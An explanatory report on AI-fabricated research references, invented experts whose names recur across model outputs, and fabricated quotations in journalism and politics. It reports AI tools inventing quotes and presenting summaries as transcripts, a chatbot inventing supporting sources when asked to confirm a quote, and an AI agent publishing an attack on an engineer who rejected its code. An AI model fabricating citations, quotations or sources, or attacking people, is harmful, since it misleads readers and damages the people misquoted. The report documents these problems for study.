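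Both audits include PubMed Central, but their rates differ by a factor of roughly 20. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. With about 39 checked references in an average paper, that is 0.013% of references, compared with the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for August.

Much of the gap probably comes from the 28.5 million references that Topaz's team excluded because they had no identifier. Nobody registers an identifier for a paper that does not exist, so fabricated references are likely to be concentrated in that group. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report of the audit suspects that publishers' matching software added most of the working identifiers found on fabricated references. The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, but it did not estimate how many it missed, so its count is best read as a minimum.

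### Hand checks and a 17% result that fell to 0.14%

Several smaller audits had people look up every reference that software flagged. Xu and colleagues ran their title-matching program on 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and sixteen assistants spent about a month searching for the flagged ones. More than half were real, a fifth were not academic works, and only 739 (29%) were invalid.

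From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of the papers contained an invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. At the old rate, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have contained one, so the excess is roughly 105 papers. Some of the errors clearly did not come from language models. Sixteen papers cite a well-known study called AugMix under a wrong title, apparently because the "cite" button on the reviewing site OpenReview supplied it.

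In April 2026 Naddaf and Quill described a similar exercise across all subjects. Journalists at *Nature* checked the 100 publications that software had rated most suspicious among about 4,000 from 2025. They confirmed an invalid reference in 65, found that 22 were false alarms and were unsure about the other 13. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 holds for the roughly 7 million publications that year, more than 110,000 contain at least one invalid reference. This estimate is of publications, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted references, so the two can't be compared directly, but it is independent evidence of a large-scale problem.

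The rise is also visible in single fields. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 hallucinated references among 464 candidates. One conference had 3 in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026.

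An audit without a baseline or a hand check can produce a badly wrong figure. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter, an information systems researcher at Bakırçay University in Turkey, reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how that number fitted the paper's own breakdown, İlter re-examined the data and replaced the paper in November. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) now reports 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

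Most of the error came from extracting the references from PDF files. The conversion often dropped spaces, so an identifier ran into the web address printed after it. The program then looked up the whole string, found nothing and marked the identifier as invented. It also read scraps of tables and captions as references. None of the 939 citations flagged as phantoms was fabricated. At least 652 were real works correctly cited, and 208 did not correspond to any reference.

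The program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references. It had missed all 13 and flagged hundreds of genuine references as fabricated.

For the new version, İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files, kept "not found" separate from "could not check", and reviewed 326 doubtful references with help from the AI model Claude. No second person checked the verdicts. Nine of the 13 fabrications are what he calls chimeric references, which mix parts of real publications. One pairs the correct arXiv identifier of a real paper, Self-Refine, with invented authors and a longer title, so looking up the identifier would seem to confirm the reference.

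Zhao and colleagues also took some references from PDFs, but if text was garbled at a constant rate, the errors would also be in their baseline and cancel out. Chimeras are a bigger problem, because an invented title that only adds words to the end of a real one counts as a match under their rules. This is another reason to think they undercount. Even so, İlter's rate is lower than their 0.39% for arXiv. His sample is small and limited to surveys, and 11 of his 13 fabrications come from two papers, so a different 50 papers could easily have given another rate.

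Definitions also differ. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts both works that do not exist and real works cited with substantially wrong author lists. A search by title would miss the second kind.

These audits check only whether a cited work exists and, in some cases, whether its details are right, so a paper whose citations were all unfaithful could pass every one. Zhao and colleagues think unfaithful citations are more common than invented ones. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, calls inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations the "bigger and more important problem" and says researchers are far from being able to detect them.

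### Few corrections, and a ban

When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. They had corrected, retracted or otherwise responded to about 45. Some of the papers were only weeks old, and many publishers may not have known about the problem. But other articles had already cited some of the invented works, and some had appeared in systematic reviews that inform medical care.

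Editors disagree about how to respond. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two medical journals, want publishers to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz told Retraction Watch that he would retract only when the invented references are central to the conclusions, as in a paper on urinary surgery where 18 of 30 references were false. He prefers a correction for papers with only one or two, which made up 91% of the affected papers in his data. His approach seems more proportionate, but it requires someone to judge how each reference was used in the argument, and it works only if publishers issue the corrections.

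Corrections can be quick. Cabanac reported the garbled reference to his preprint in January 2026, and the *International Dental Journal* corrected it in March. Springer Nature's *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* was much slower. In November 2025 it published an article criticising PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published research. The article credited Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, with a *Nature* article that does not exist. PubPeer users soon pointed out five apparently non-existent references. A year later the journal had not updated the article, according to Retraction Watch (*A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference*, 2026). Springer Nature had told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions containing hallucinated references.

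arXiv has turned to penalties. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, cite a *Nature* report from 2026 that researchers who use hallucinated references will face a ban from the site. A ban gives authors a stronger reason to check their lists than a correction that may never arrive. It also makes a false accusation much more serious, and the available software makes many.

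Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references from three documents, of which 33 references were faulty. RefChecker caught the most, 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 faulty ones. The test was small, and real submissions may be easier for the tools to read. But if RefChecker performed the same on 10,000 ordinary arXiv references, of which about 39 are invented, it would catch about 38 of them and flag about 5,050 real ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Badalova and Mayr advise checking flagged references by hand before deciding anything.

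## Experts and officials who do not exist

Zhao and colleagues could check millions of references because catalogues list most real papers. There is no such catalogue of experts, so an invented expert usually goes unnoticed unless someone at the organisation named in the article happens to read it.

EFF staff found that in the two months to June 2026, News-USA Today had quoted five people it falsely identified as EFF employees: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. The EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. On 9 June, after those attempts, the site published a story quoting "Jared Cohen" as the EFF's executive director, though the EFF has no director by that name. Richman's post about the site lists the names but not the topics of the quotes, so readers can't judge how far the quotes misrepresented the group's views.

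In September 2025 the EFF described a series of false quotations, most of them attributed to its real lawyers and technologists. The exception was a quotation in an *Arabian Post* article of 18 June 2025 about tools that residents use to monitor their neighbourhoods. The article quoted "privacy advocate Linh Nguyen" of the EFF as saying that crowdsourced policing was "useful in forcing transparency" but could lead to misidentification and fear-mongering. Nobody at the EFF remembered a colleague of that name, and the group could find no Linh Nguyen working in digital privacy. The *Arabian Post* removed the article after the EFF alerted an editor.

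The quote is bland enough that almost any digital rights group might have said it, so readers have little reason to check it. A language model could easily have written it, but so could a careless journalist, and in its 2025 post the EFF allows for "human sloppiness" as well as AI. The one editor who admitted that AI tools had produced false EFF quotes ran a different site, WinBuzzer, and those quotes were attributed to real staff.

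### Why models return to the same names

A chatbot normally starts each conversation afresh, so it can give the same likely name, such as Elena Vasquez, to the scientists it invents for a thousand separate users. A novelist who had just used that name would pick another for the next scientist. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) use the term "name prior" for a model's preference among names when the request doesn't specify one.

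Models given extra training on text written by Claude Sonnet kept mentioning a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in five unrelated subject areas. Claude had evidently used her as its standard expert, and the other models had learned the name from its text.

Several writers have suggested where such names come from. Guillaume Laforge found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions from a science fiction dataset. Max Read thinks "Elara Voss" combines characters from two video games. Michael Wagner blames the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers. These are plausible guesses, but testing them would require training models with and without the suspected material.

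Brzozowski and Chung gave sets of 30 prompts to nine versions of Claude, about ten of GPT and one of Gemini. One set asked for a single fictional expert, such as a marine biologist or the lead author of an imaginary paper. Another asked for two people, such as co-authors or laboratory directors, and a third, not used with GPT, asked for three. The software chose each word in proportion to the probability the model gave it, so a name that recurred often was one to which the model gave a high probability. The table gives the highest rates for each family.

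| Model family | Favourite expert | Share of single-expert answers | Usual partner | Share of two-expert answers with both names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | None | n/a |

Some versions of Claude also added a third expert, Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo. A model writes one piece at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far, so one expert's name can make a particular name more likely for the next.

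Brzozowski and Chung write that the pairs occur far more often than chance would produce, but their figures for Claude support a weaker claim. In the two-expert answers from Claude Sonnet 4, Elena Vasquez appeared 60% of the time and Marcus Chen 30%. If the names were unrelated, both would still appear together in 0.60 × 0.30 = 18% of answers, or between five and six out of 30. The actual number was seven, and luck could easily explain the difference. The evidence is stronger across all nine versions, where 26 answers contained both names, compared with about 13 if the names were unrelated. The two names therefore do seem to appear together more often than chance would produce, at roughly twice the rate.

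The names that models use most often change from version to version. Elena Vasquez appeared in 67% of single-expert answers from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in only about 7% of those from Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung interpret this drop as deliberate suppression by the developer, but they could see only the models' answers, and a change in the training data might have had the same effect.

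The names a model prefers also depend on the job. In a test that Brzozowski and Chung cite, Jochen Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hundred times to name a software developer and got Marcus Chen every time. The same model never used that name in Brzozowski and Chung's 30 single-expert answers, which were mostly about scientists.

### What a name can reveal about its origin

404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* suggests that papers listing Elena Vasquez as an author probably came from Claude Sonnet 4, but the study's figures don't justify that much confidence. Elena Vasquez appeared in 64 of the nine Claude versions' 270 single-expert answers, and Sonnet 4 wrote 20 of those 64. If each version had written the same amount of text about experts, the chance that a given Elena Vasquez came from Sonnet 4 would be 20/64, or 31%. Accounting for real authors with that name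 and for other companies' models would lower the estimate further.

A name can also appear on a website whose owner never used a model. Brzozowski and Chung found Elena Vasquez among the sample customers in a ready-made testimonial panel for web pages. Anyone who installs the panel and forgets to replace the sample text publishes her name. Brzozowski and Chung suspect that a model wrote the original template, but one can't tell from the name how the owner wrote the rest of the site.

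Portraits can be better evidence. One site presents Vasquez, Chen and Okonkwo as its faculty, and Vasquez's portrait shows a quill floating above the desk, a typical image-generator mistake. The pictures on a therapy practice's staff page came from a public stock-photo library, so they don't depict the named therapists, but that doesn't establish who or what wrote the page.

Brzozowski told 404 Media that names may soon become less useful for identifying particular models. Generated pages full of these names are now on the web, where any developer can collect them as training data.

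### The 1,655 records on Zenodo

Zenodo is a research repository run by CERN, the European physics laboratory. Anyone with a free account can upload a document and receive a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals use for their articles. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records there that they call "ghost-authored". They searched for two journal titles that had appeared on suspicious papers, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, rather than for the names that models often produce. The search returned 1,661 records, but six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name.

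Elena Vasquez is listed as an author on 77 of the 1,655 records, or fewer than 5%. Hers is still the most frequent author name in the collection, even though nobody had searched for it. Liam Chen is next with 74, but no model in the tests produced his name especially often. The case against the other records rests on different evidence.

Neither journal has an entry in Crossref. Both have working websites, and at least one site uses the serial number of a real Chinese journal. Nearly all the uploads took place in March and April 2026, at more than 25 a day, after a long period of one or two a month. Someone had almost certainly automated the process.

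The records also give publication dates from 2020 to 2023, although the DOI registry's timestamps show that it registered 99% of them in those two months of 2026. Brzozowski and Chung call this gap proof of deliberate backdating, but it proves little on its own, since a researcher who deposits an old paper creates the same gap. Together with the unregistered journals and the burst of uploads, it is good evidence that the records are not genuine. It is weaker evidence that a model wrote the papers, and Brzozowski and Chung report no analysis of the papers' text.

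Readers often check a reference by following its DOI, but that would not expose these records, because the DOI works and leads to a page with the expected title and authors. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the records, but any service that collects DOI data could index them.

### How the study dealt with real people

Many real people are called Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen. To avoid accusing them, Brzozowski and Chung looked for a person with the stated name, field and employer in each case they describe, and found none. They also searched ResearchGate, a networking site for academics, and reviewed the results by hand, which left 436 publication records whose authors they could not trace to a real person. They concede that some of these authors may exist, because a new researcher with few publications might leave as little trace as an invented one.

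They used a control group to test whether such names were becoming more common on ResearchGate. They matched six of the surnames the models use most with six of similar background, such as Ramirez for Vasquez and Liu for Chen, and searched for pages containing two surnames from the same group. If the site were growing, or Google were favouring recent pages, the counts for both groups should rise. The count for the control surnames stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026, while the count for the models' surnames rose to 62 in April 2026.

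The comparison was uneven, though, because Brzozowski and Chung collected up to 30 results for each search on the favourite names but only one page, normally ten results, for each control search. The control group could therefore show only a much smaller surge. The researchers also had dates for only 239 of the 436 records. The rise may well be real, but the gap between the groups is probably exaggerated.

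All the prompts asked for fictional people, so the models did nothing wrong by inventing them. The study cannot show how often a model invents an expert when a journalist asks for a real one, but it helps explain why the experts invented in such cases resemble one another. The researchers tracked only the first of the five false EFF employees' names, "Sarah Chen", which appeared in up to 13% of Claude's single-expert answers.

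### "Dr. Elena Vasquez" and the death of Alex Pretti

On 24 January 2026, US Border Patrol agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse who had been protesting against an immigration crackdown, according to Snopes (2026). Three days later, the website BuzzReport247 published an article claiming that his hospital had dismissed him in October over complaints about his conduct with patients. It cited "Dr. Elena Vasquez", executive director of "Lakeshore Medical Center". According to MEAWW's *Fact Check* (2026), the article had her describe an internal review and "five documented incidents".

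The story was false. Pretti worked at the Minneapolis hospital of the Department of Veterans Affairs, as the head of the department, his union and several colleagues confirmed. In *Fact Check*, an article for the site Lead Stories, Malashenko (2026) could not find a Lakeshore Medical Center in Minnesota on Google Maps. Pretti's nursing licence was active and showed no disciplinary action. The false story also gave his age as 42 and used an altered photograph of another man.

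Malashenko could refute the story without proving that Vasquez did not exist, because the article made many other claims she could check. If the article had named the right hospital and left out the age and the photograph, the refutation would have depended much more on the hospital's willingness to discuss a dead employee.

A Facebook page called Anchor Desk promoted the article, and X users shared screenshots. Gizmodo reports that the screenshots showed a headline beginning "Hospital Director Speaks Out". Anyone who saw only the headline had a job title but no name to look up. One X user asked how the mainstream media had missed the story, though the lack of other reports was a reason to doubt it.

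Snopes' *Top headlines* newsletter lists the site's debunking of the rumour as the week's most popular article, with 522,423 views. Nobody seems to have counted how many people saw the rumour, so it is hard to say how many of them the correction reached. Pretti's family and friends said he had become the target of a smear campaign.

### Did AI write the Vasquez story?

Meta's public data show that someone in Vietnam manages the Anchor Desk page. Malashenko attributes the article to a spam operation that uses AI to write false stories and earns money from the advertisements beside them. In *Beware Of Fake Fan Pages Spreading False Stories About Your Favorite Celebrities*, her colleague Duke (2025) explains that Lead Stories recognises the operation's work by signs such as stilted quotes, stock emotional phrases and dozens of almost identical stories with different celebrities' names. People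 can write that way too, especially from a template, so these signs are stronger evidence of mass production than of AI.

In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) traced 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that had published 355,296 posts since the start of 2025. That volume makes the use of AI more likely. They checked 5,894 posts on the network's Canadian news pages and found 54% false or unsupported. A typical post combined a real topic with an invented quote, statistic or dramatic scene. The Pretti article follows the same pattern, but that doesn't prove it came from these pages.

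The director's name, which Brzozowski pointed out to 404 Media, is another clue. It would be an odd coincidence for a human writer to choose the name Claude most often gives invented experts. But the study asked mainly about scientists, and Voss's test shows that the name a model invents can depend heavily on the expert's job. AI authorship seems likely on all this evidence, though identifying the AI as Claude is little more than a guess.

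Even if a model did write the article, "hallucination" may be the wrong word, because a spammer who asks for a scandal about a dead man wants the model to make things up. The false accusation would have been intentional, though the stock name may have been accidental.

### Why people are harder to check than papers

If a search for a paper finds nothing, that is good evidence that the paper does not exist, but a search for "Sarah Chen" finds many real people. The reader then has to work out whether any of them holds the job described, and often only the employer knows.

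Staff pages can help confirm that a person exists, but they are incomplete. The EFF publishes a staff list with biographies, but it identifies one web developer only as Artemis. Such lists often omit contractors and volunteers, and rarely include people who have left. In the case of Linh Nguyen, the EFF itself relied partly on colleagues' memories.

Some professions have public registers, so anyone, including Malashenko, could look up Pretti's nursing licence. Hospital directors and policy experts do not generally need a licence, so there was no similar public record to check for the woman who accused him.

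An online profile is weak proof that a person exists, because people can create one for an invented expert. Research Gold, a company that sold medical research it said was done by humans, listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder and lead methodologist. The company removed her after 404 Media reported that AI had produced everything the company offered. ResearchGate verifies some accounts through a university email address, but this shows only that the account holder controls the address. One account verified this way lists 35 papers, on subjects from oil refineries to radiography, with Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne among the co-authors.

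Invented people can also contact real ones. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes an email that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, received from a reporter called "Michael Chen". Calvin became suspicious because the questions were loaded and Chen would accept only written answers. An acquaintance ran the email through an AI detector, and the reporter turned out to be machine-generated. The news site had published nearly 100 articles, and the quotes its fake reporters collected were genuine, so checking them with the people quoted would have revealed nothing wrong.

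Security reporting is especially vulnerable to invented experts and officials. Intelligence agencies don't publish staff lists and may refuse to confirm that someone works for them. Reporters often protect their sources by calling them "a senior official" or "a person familiar with the matter". Readers accept this because an editor is supposed to know who the source is. On a site with no such editor, an invented official can also go unnamed, which leaves readers with nothing to search for. States have also exploited this trust by creating false identities.

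It is often quicker to check the organisation and the claim than the person. If an article describes a dismissal at a hospital that does not appear on a map, the reader already has reason to doubt it. When the organisation is real, a call to its press office will usually settle the matter, provided the reader gets the number from somewhere other than the article.

### Real people who share the names

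Invented experts can cause trouble for real people with the same names. The EFF's supposed director in the News-USA Today story shares the name Jared Cohen with the founder of Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats. A reader who searched for the name could easily find the founder and attribute to him opinions he never expressed. Searches for a real doctor named Elena Vasquez now also return an invented hospital director who slandered a dead nurse.

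Treating these names as a warning sign may do further damage. 404 Media suggests that they could make generated papers easier to detect, but the names models generate most often include common Hispanic, Chinese and Nigerian surnames. An editor who relied on them would question real researchers from those backgrounds more often than others. Brzozowski and Chung used the names more safely on Zenodo, where one appeared in a collection that was already suspicious for other reasons.

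## Invented quotations from real people

Language models can also attribute invented quotations to real people in real jobs. Anyone who looks up one of these people will find a staff page, a list of publications and perhaps years of comment on the subject, but none of this shows that the person said the quoted words.

### Vandermeersch's newsletter about journalism

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper *NRC* for nine years and later ran the Irish business of Mediahuis, the Belgian group that owns *NRC*. In 2025 Mediahuis made him its "Journalism and Society" fellow, and that October he began a newsletter about the threats to journalism, including AI. He wrote about British newspapers that had quoted experts who did not exist.

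On 19 March 2026 *NRC* reported that 15 of his 53 posts contained quotations missing from the publications he cited for them. There were dozens of such quotations, and seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had not said the words in those publications or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else. The columnist Fintan O'Toole translates the findings in The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (2026).

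A freelance journalist, Menno van den Bos, made the discovery. He suspected that AI had introduced errors into a write-up of the "Journalism 2050" issue, a real project of the *Columbia Journalism Review* and Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, and he contacted both organisations in early March. *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), by the Columbia professor Emily Bell in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that none of the eight commentators, academics and journalists whom Vandermeersch quoted from the issue appeared anywhere in the project. Bell was one of the eight and does co-host the project's podcast, but she had not said the words attributed to her there either.

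Vandermeersch quoted her as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When *NRC* asked whether she had said this, she replied, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot", according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026).

In his apology, *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch says he used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Notebook to summarise reports, trusted the summaries and wrote from them. He says he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and that some of them reflected his own interpretation. This leaves it unclear who added the quotation marks. As The Irish Times points out, the tools may have produced complete quotations that he failed to check, or he may have turned their summaries into direct speech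 himself, which would be worse. He declined to comment further.

Bell rejects the paraphrase explanation because there were no words to paraphrase. Her objection is convincing for the Journalism 2050 quotations, since the people quoted had contributed nothing that a summary could misword. A chatbot most likely supplied both the names and the words. Paraphrase could still explain quotations in other posts, if the people quoted appeared in the publications he cited.

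Mediahuis's rules should have prevented this, since they required staff to make sure that direct quotations gave the actual words spoken and to correct mistakes promptly. But Vandermeersch seems to have run the newsletter himself, without an editor. The *Sunday Independent* and the *Belfast Telegraph* also published some of the posts as articles. The editors of the group's Irish papers had reported to him as chief executive only months earlier, which probably made it harder to question his sources. The project he was writing about was checked more carefully, since the credits in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Journalism 2050 Issue* name four fact-checkers.

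Vandermeersch had known about some of the false quotations for months and corrected none of them. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) says he discovered false quotations in two articles in 2025. After *NRC*'s report, the two newspapers took his articles down and Mediahuis temporarily suspended him. Its chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, said "this should never have happened" (quoted in The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*).

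### Rosenbaum's book about truth

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* examines how AI is changing people's sense of what is real. *The New York Times* reported about a week after the book's release that it contained fabricated and misattributed quotations.

The Daily Beast's *Author Busted Using Fake AI-Generated Quotes in Book Critiquing AI* summarises what the people quoted in the book told the *Times*. A chapter on AI-generated falsehoods falsely quotes the technology journalist Kara Swisher as comparing a language model to a mirror that is "ultimately empty behind the surface". Swisher complained that the quotation made her sound pompous.

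The book also attributed several quotations to the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her book *How Emotions Are Made*, including "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth—they're how we construct truth." Barrett said the quotations were not in her book and were also wrong. She does not regard emotions as reactions, and she tends to avoid the word "truth" in scientific contexts. A colleague in her field might have noticed these errors, but most readers and copy editors would not. Anyone with an electronic copy of her book could have searched for the quotations in a minute.

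Rosenbaum attributed a quotation from the writer Meredith Broussard to her book *Artificial Unintelligence*, but she had actually said the words in a 2023 radio interview. A search of the book would have found nothing, as with Barrett. A failed search therefore shows that the attribution is wrong, but it doesn't prove that someone made up the words.

Rosenbaum disclosed in the acknowledgements that he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. This did not help readers much, because they could not tell from it which passages to distrust. He took responsibility for what he called "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes", began an investigation into how they had entered the manuscript, and promised to correct future editions.

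### How a summary becomes a quotation

*The New York Times* also published an invented quotation, and its explanation shows clearly how a summary can be presented as a quotation. On 14 April 2026 its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre on members of his party who had joined the governing Liberals. According to her article, he called them "turncoats" in a March speech and said that if they had "any shred of integrity left" they should resign that night and run in by-elections the next day.

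A New York Times reporter quoted Poilievre as saying something he never said. According to the newspaper's account, reported in Cyca (2026), *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, she had asked an AI tool to find his most recent public remarks. It returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like transcribed quotations. The quotation she used was a summary the tool had written.

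The *Times* later replaced the invented quotation with a passage from a speech Poilievre gave in April, in which he said that the defectors' constituents should be able to "petition to throw them out". In the invented version, he instead called on the defectors to resign. He also did not call them turncoats in the April speech, according to the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog.

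A reporter taking notes by hand puts quotation marks around words copied exactly. A language model adds them because they often follow a phrase like "Poilievre said", whether or not the words inside are exact. It can misquote a speech even when the full text is in its prompt, because ordinary text generation doesn't force it to copy word for word. It may shorten a remark or combine several and still put the result in quotation marks.

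The summary then goes into the writer's notes, where its quotations look the same as those the writer copied personally. After that, people mostly check whether a quotation is clear, short and relevant. An invented one often does well because the model wrote it to suit the request, while real speakers hesitate and qualify what they say. Vandermeersch writes that the models produce "irresistible quotes". If a summary contains nine genuine quotations and one invented one, the writer may well pick the invented one because it reads best.

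The only way to catch the error is to compare the quotation with the original. For a written source, ordinary software could search the document for each quotation and flag any that are missing. Checking a speech requires either a reliable transcript or someone to listen to the recording. In the Poilievre case, the tool had supplied a link to the video.

### Asking the tool for its source

Asking a chatbot to confirm a quotation it supplied can make things worse. Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, read out a series of quotations from Swedish feminists in a speech at the Almedalen political festival on 27 June 2025. She attributed one to the journalist Elina Pahnke: "Men's power is not an abstraction - it is concrete, and it crushes lives".

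Pahnke could not remember writing it and found no evidence that she had. She asked Busch's party, the Christian Democrats, where the line came from, and described the matter in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* on 14 August. The Local's *Sweden's Deputy PM admits to using fake AI quote in landmark speech* (2025) reports that Busch apologised on Facebook the same evening and said that an AI tool had made up the quotation.

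A hostile blog post by Niklas, *Ebba Busch lies, singles out a journalist in a speech*, includes a translation of the apology. When Busch's staff asked the tool where the quotation came from, it cited a deleted post on X, with a date, status number and like count. It also cited a 2017 issue of the newspaper *Arbetet*. Both were hard to check because Pahnke's account was private and the issue was not available digitally. Busch concluded that the tool had probably fabricated these sources too.

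This is circular confirmation within a single conversation. The tool's second answer was no more reliable than its first, and the status number only made the second answer look better researched. The party could have checked the quotation by asking Pahnke before the speech.

Busch called the quotation a paraphrase of things said in other contexts. Pahnke replied that she had not been "misquoted", because Busch had made up the whole thing. She pointed out a similar text by a colleague, Tone Schunnesson, headlined "Misogyny is not abstraction - it kills women". If the model drew on that text, it paraphrased a different writer.

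The quotations attributed to Pahnke, Bell and Barrett all follow the pattern "not X but Y", which many people associate with chatbots. One reader of Vandermeersch's apology suspected that AI had written it, partly because of the sentence "That was not just careless—it was wrong." But Schunnesson's headline follows the pattern too, and she wrote it around 2020, before ChatGPT existed. An editor might reasonably check a quotation because it follows this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove who wrote it.

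### What the corrections reached

The technology site Ars Technica corrected its mistake much faster than the others. On 13 February 2026 it published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him. Two days later, the site retracted the article in its *Editor's Note* (2026) and said that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

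| Case | Who exposed the quotation | Time from publication to correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | The man quoted | 2 days | Article retracted |
| *The New York Times* | A reader | 17 days | Real quotation and editors' note |
| Busch | The woman quoted | 48 days | Public apology |
| Vandermeersch | A freelance journalist | Up to five months | Newspaper articles removed |
| Rosenbaum | *The New York Times* | Still to come when the errors emerged | Promised for future editions |

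No editor caught any of these quotations before publication, but this is partly a selection effect, because the ones editors do catch rarely become news. The *Times* could have acted sooner. The day after publication, a reader called Iris, who had looked through Poilievre's March speeches, asked Stevis-Gridneff on Bluesky where the quotation came from. The newspaper told Cyca that the reporter did not use the site regularly.

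The *Times* changed the article on 1 May, after it had been online for over two weeks. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the article had also appeared in print, on page A7. Cyca thinks most people who will ever read the article had already seen the false version and will probably never learn of the mistake.

The quotation has continued to circulate since the correction, at least in articles about the error. In an article *The Walrus* published on 12 May, Cyca quotes it in full in the first paragraph and states in the second that Poilievre never said it. The Canadian site Unpublished then copied the article. Neither Cyca nor Pixel Envy names another news outlet that repeated the quotation as genuine. People reading these articles will see the denial, but some AI search systems retrieve short passages instead of whole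 pages and could pick up the first paragraph without the second.

Bell says that invented quotations are often impossible to get rid of once they are online. When she searched for the one attributed to her, Google's AI summary directed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on another subject. That was a poor answer, but it did not repeat the false quotation.

### How far the tool is to blame

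The writers had some reason to feel misled. The *Times* reporter's tool presented a summary as a transcript and put it next to a link to a real speech. Busch's staff received a source with a date and a status number. A company that sells a product like this shares responsibility for the result, particularly if it advertises it as a research tool.

The person quoted never agreed to rely on the tool and is harmed whether a person or a model invented the words. Readers take quotation marks to mean that the writer knows someone said exactly this. Pahnke objected to the phrase "AI blunder" because, in her view, a deputy prime minister had singled out a journalist and lied about what she had said. "Lied" may go too far if Busch believed the quotation, but Busch chose to use it against someone much less powerful without checking it.

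How far a writer can blame the tool also depends on what the writer knew. Busch called it "a completely new situation", but an opposition politician, Niels Paarup-Pedersen, replied that anyone who knows anything knows that language models hallucinate. Vandermeersch and Rosenbaum had written about the danger themselves, so they could hardly claim to be surprised. Vandermeersch could also have corrected the quotations he already knew were false.

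O'Toole concludes that journalists shouldn't use AI at all, but the cases support a narrower rule against publishing quotations from an AI tool without first finding the words in the original. The *Times* reporter could have used the tool to find the video and then listened to it.

Cyca compares the Poilievre quotation with Jayson Blair's inventions. Blair left the *Times* in 2003 after it emerged that he had regularly made up details in his stories. He deceived his editors deliberately, so the comparison is harsh on someone who trusted a bad transcript. Her complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. Futurism confirmed that Ars Technica's owner dismissed Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible for the false Shambaugh quotations. The *Times* stopped working with a freelance critic whose AI tool had plagiarised another review. After the Poilievre correction, according to Columbia Journalism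 Review, the *Times* emailed its freelancers a reminder of its rules, although the reporter who had used the quotation was a bureau chief.

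## A cybersecurity agency's footnotes and a police intelligence report

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes an annual survey of attacks on computer networks in Europe. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,875 incidents and cited their sources in footnotes "to substantiate ENISA's analysis and assessments". Of the 492 footnotes, 26 were faulty.

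Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a university in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, found the errors, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* first reported them. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* summarises the magazine's findings. Many passages seemed inconclusive to the researchers, so they clicked on the links to the cited sources, some of which did not work. "All it would have taken was one click," said Christian Dietrich, a professor at the university. In its acknowledgements, ENISA thanks several outside networks, including one of national incident response teams, for "valuable feedback and validation", but apparently none of them tried those links.

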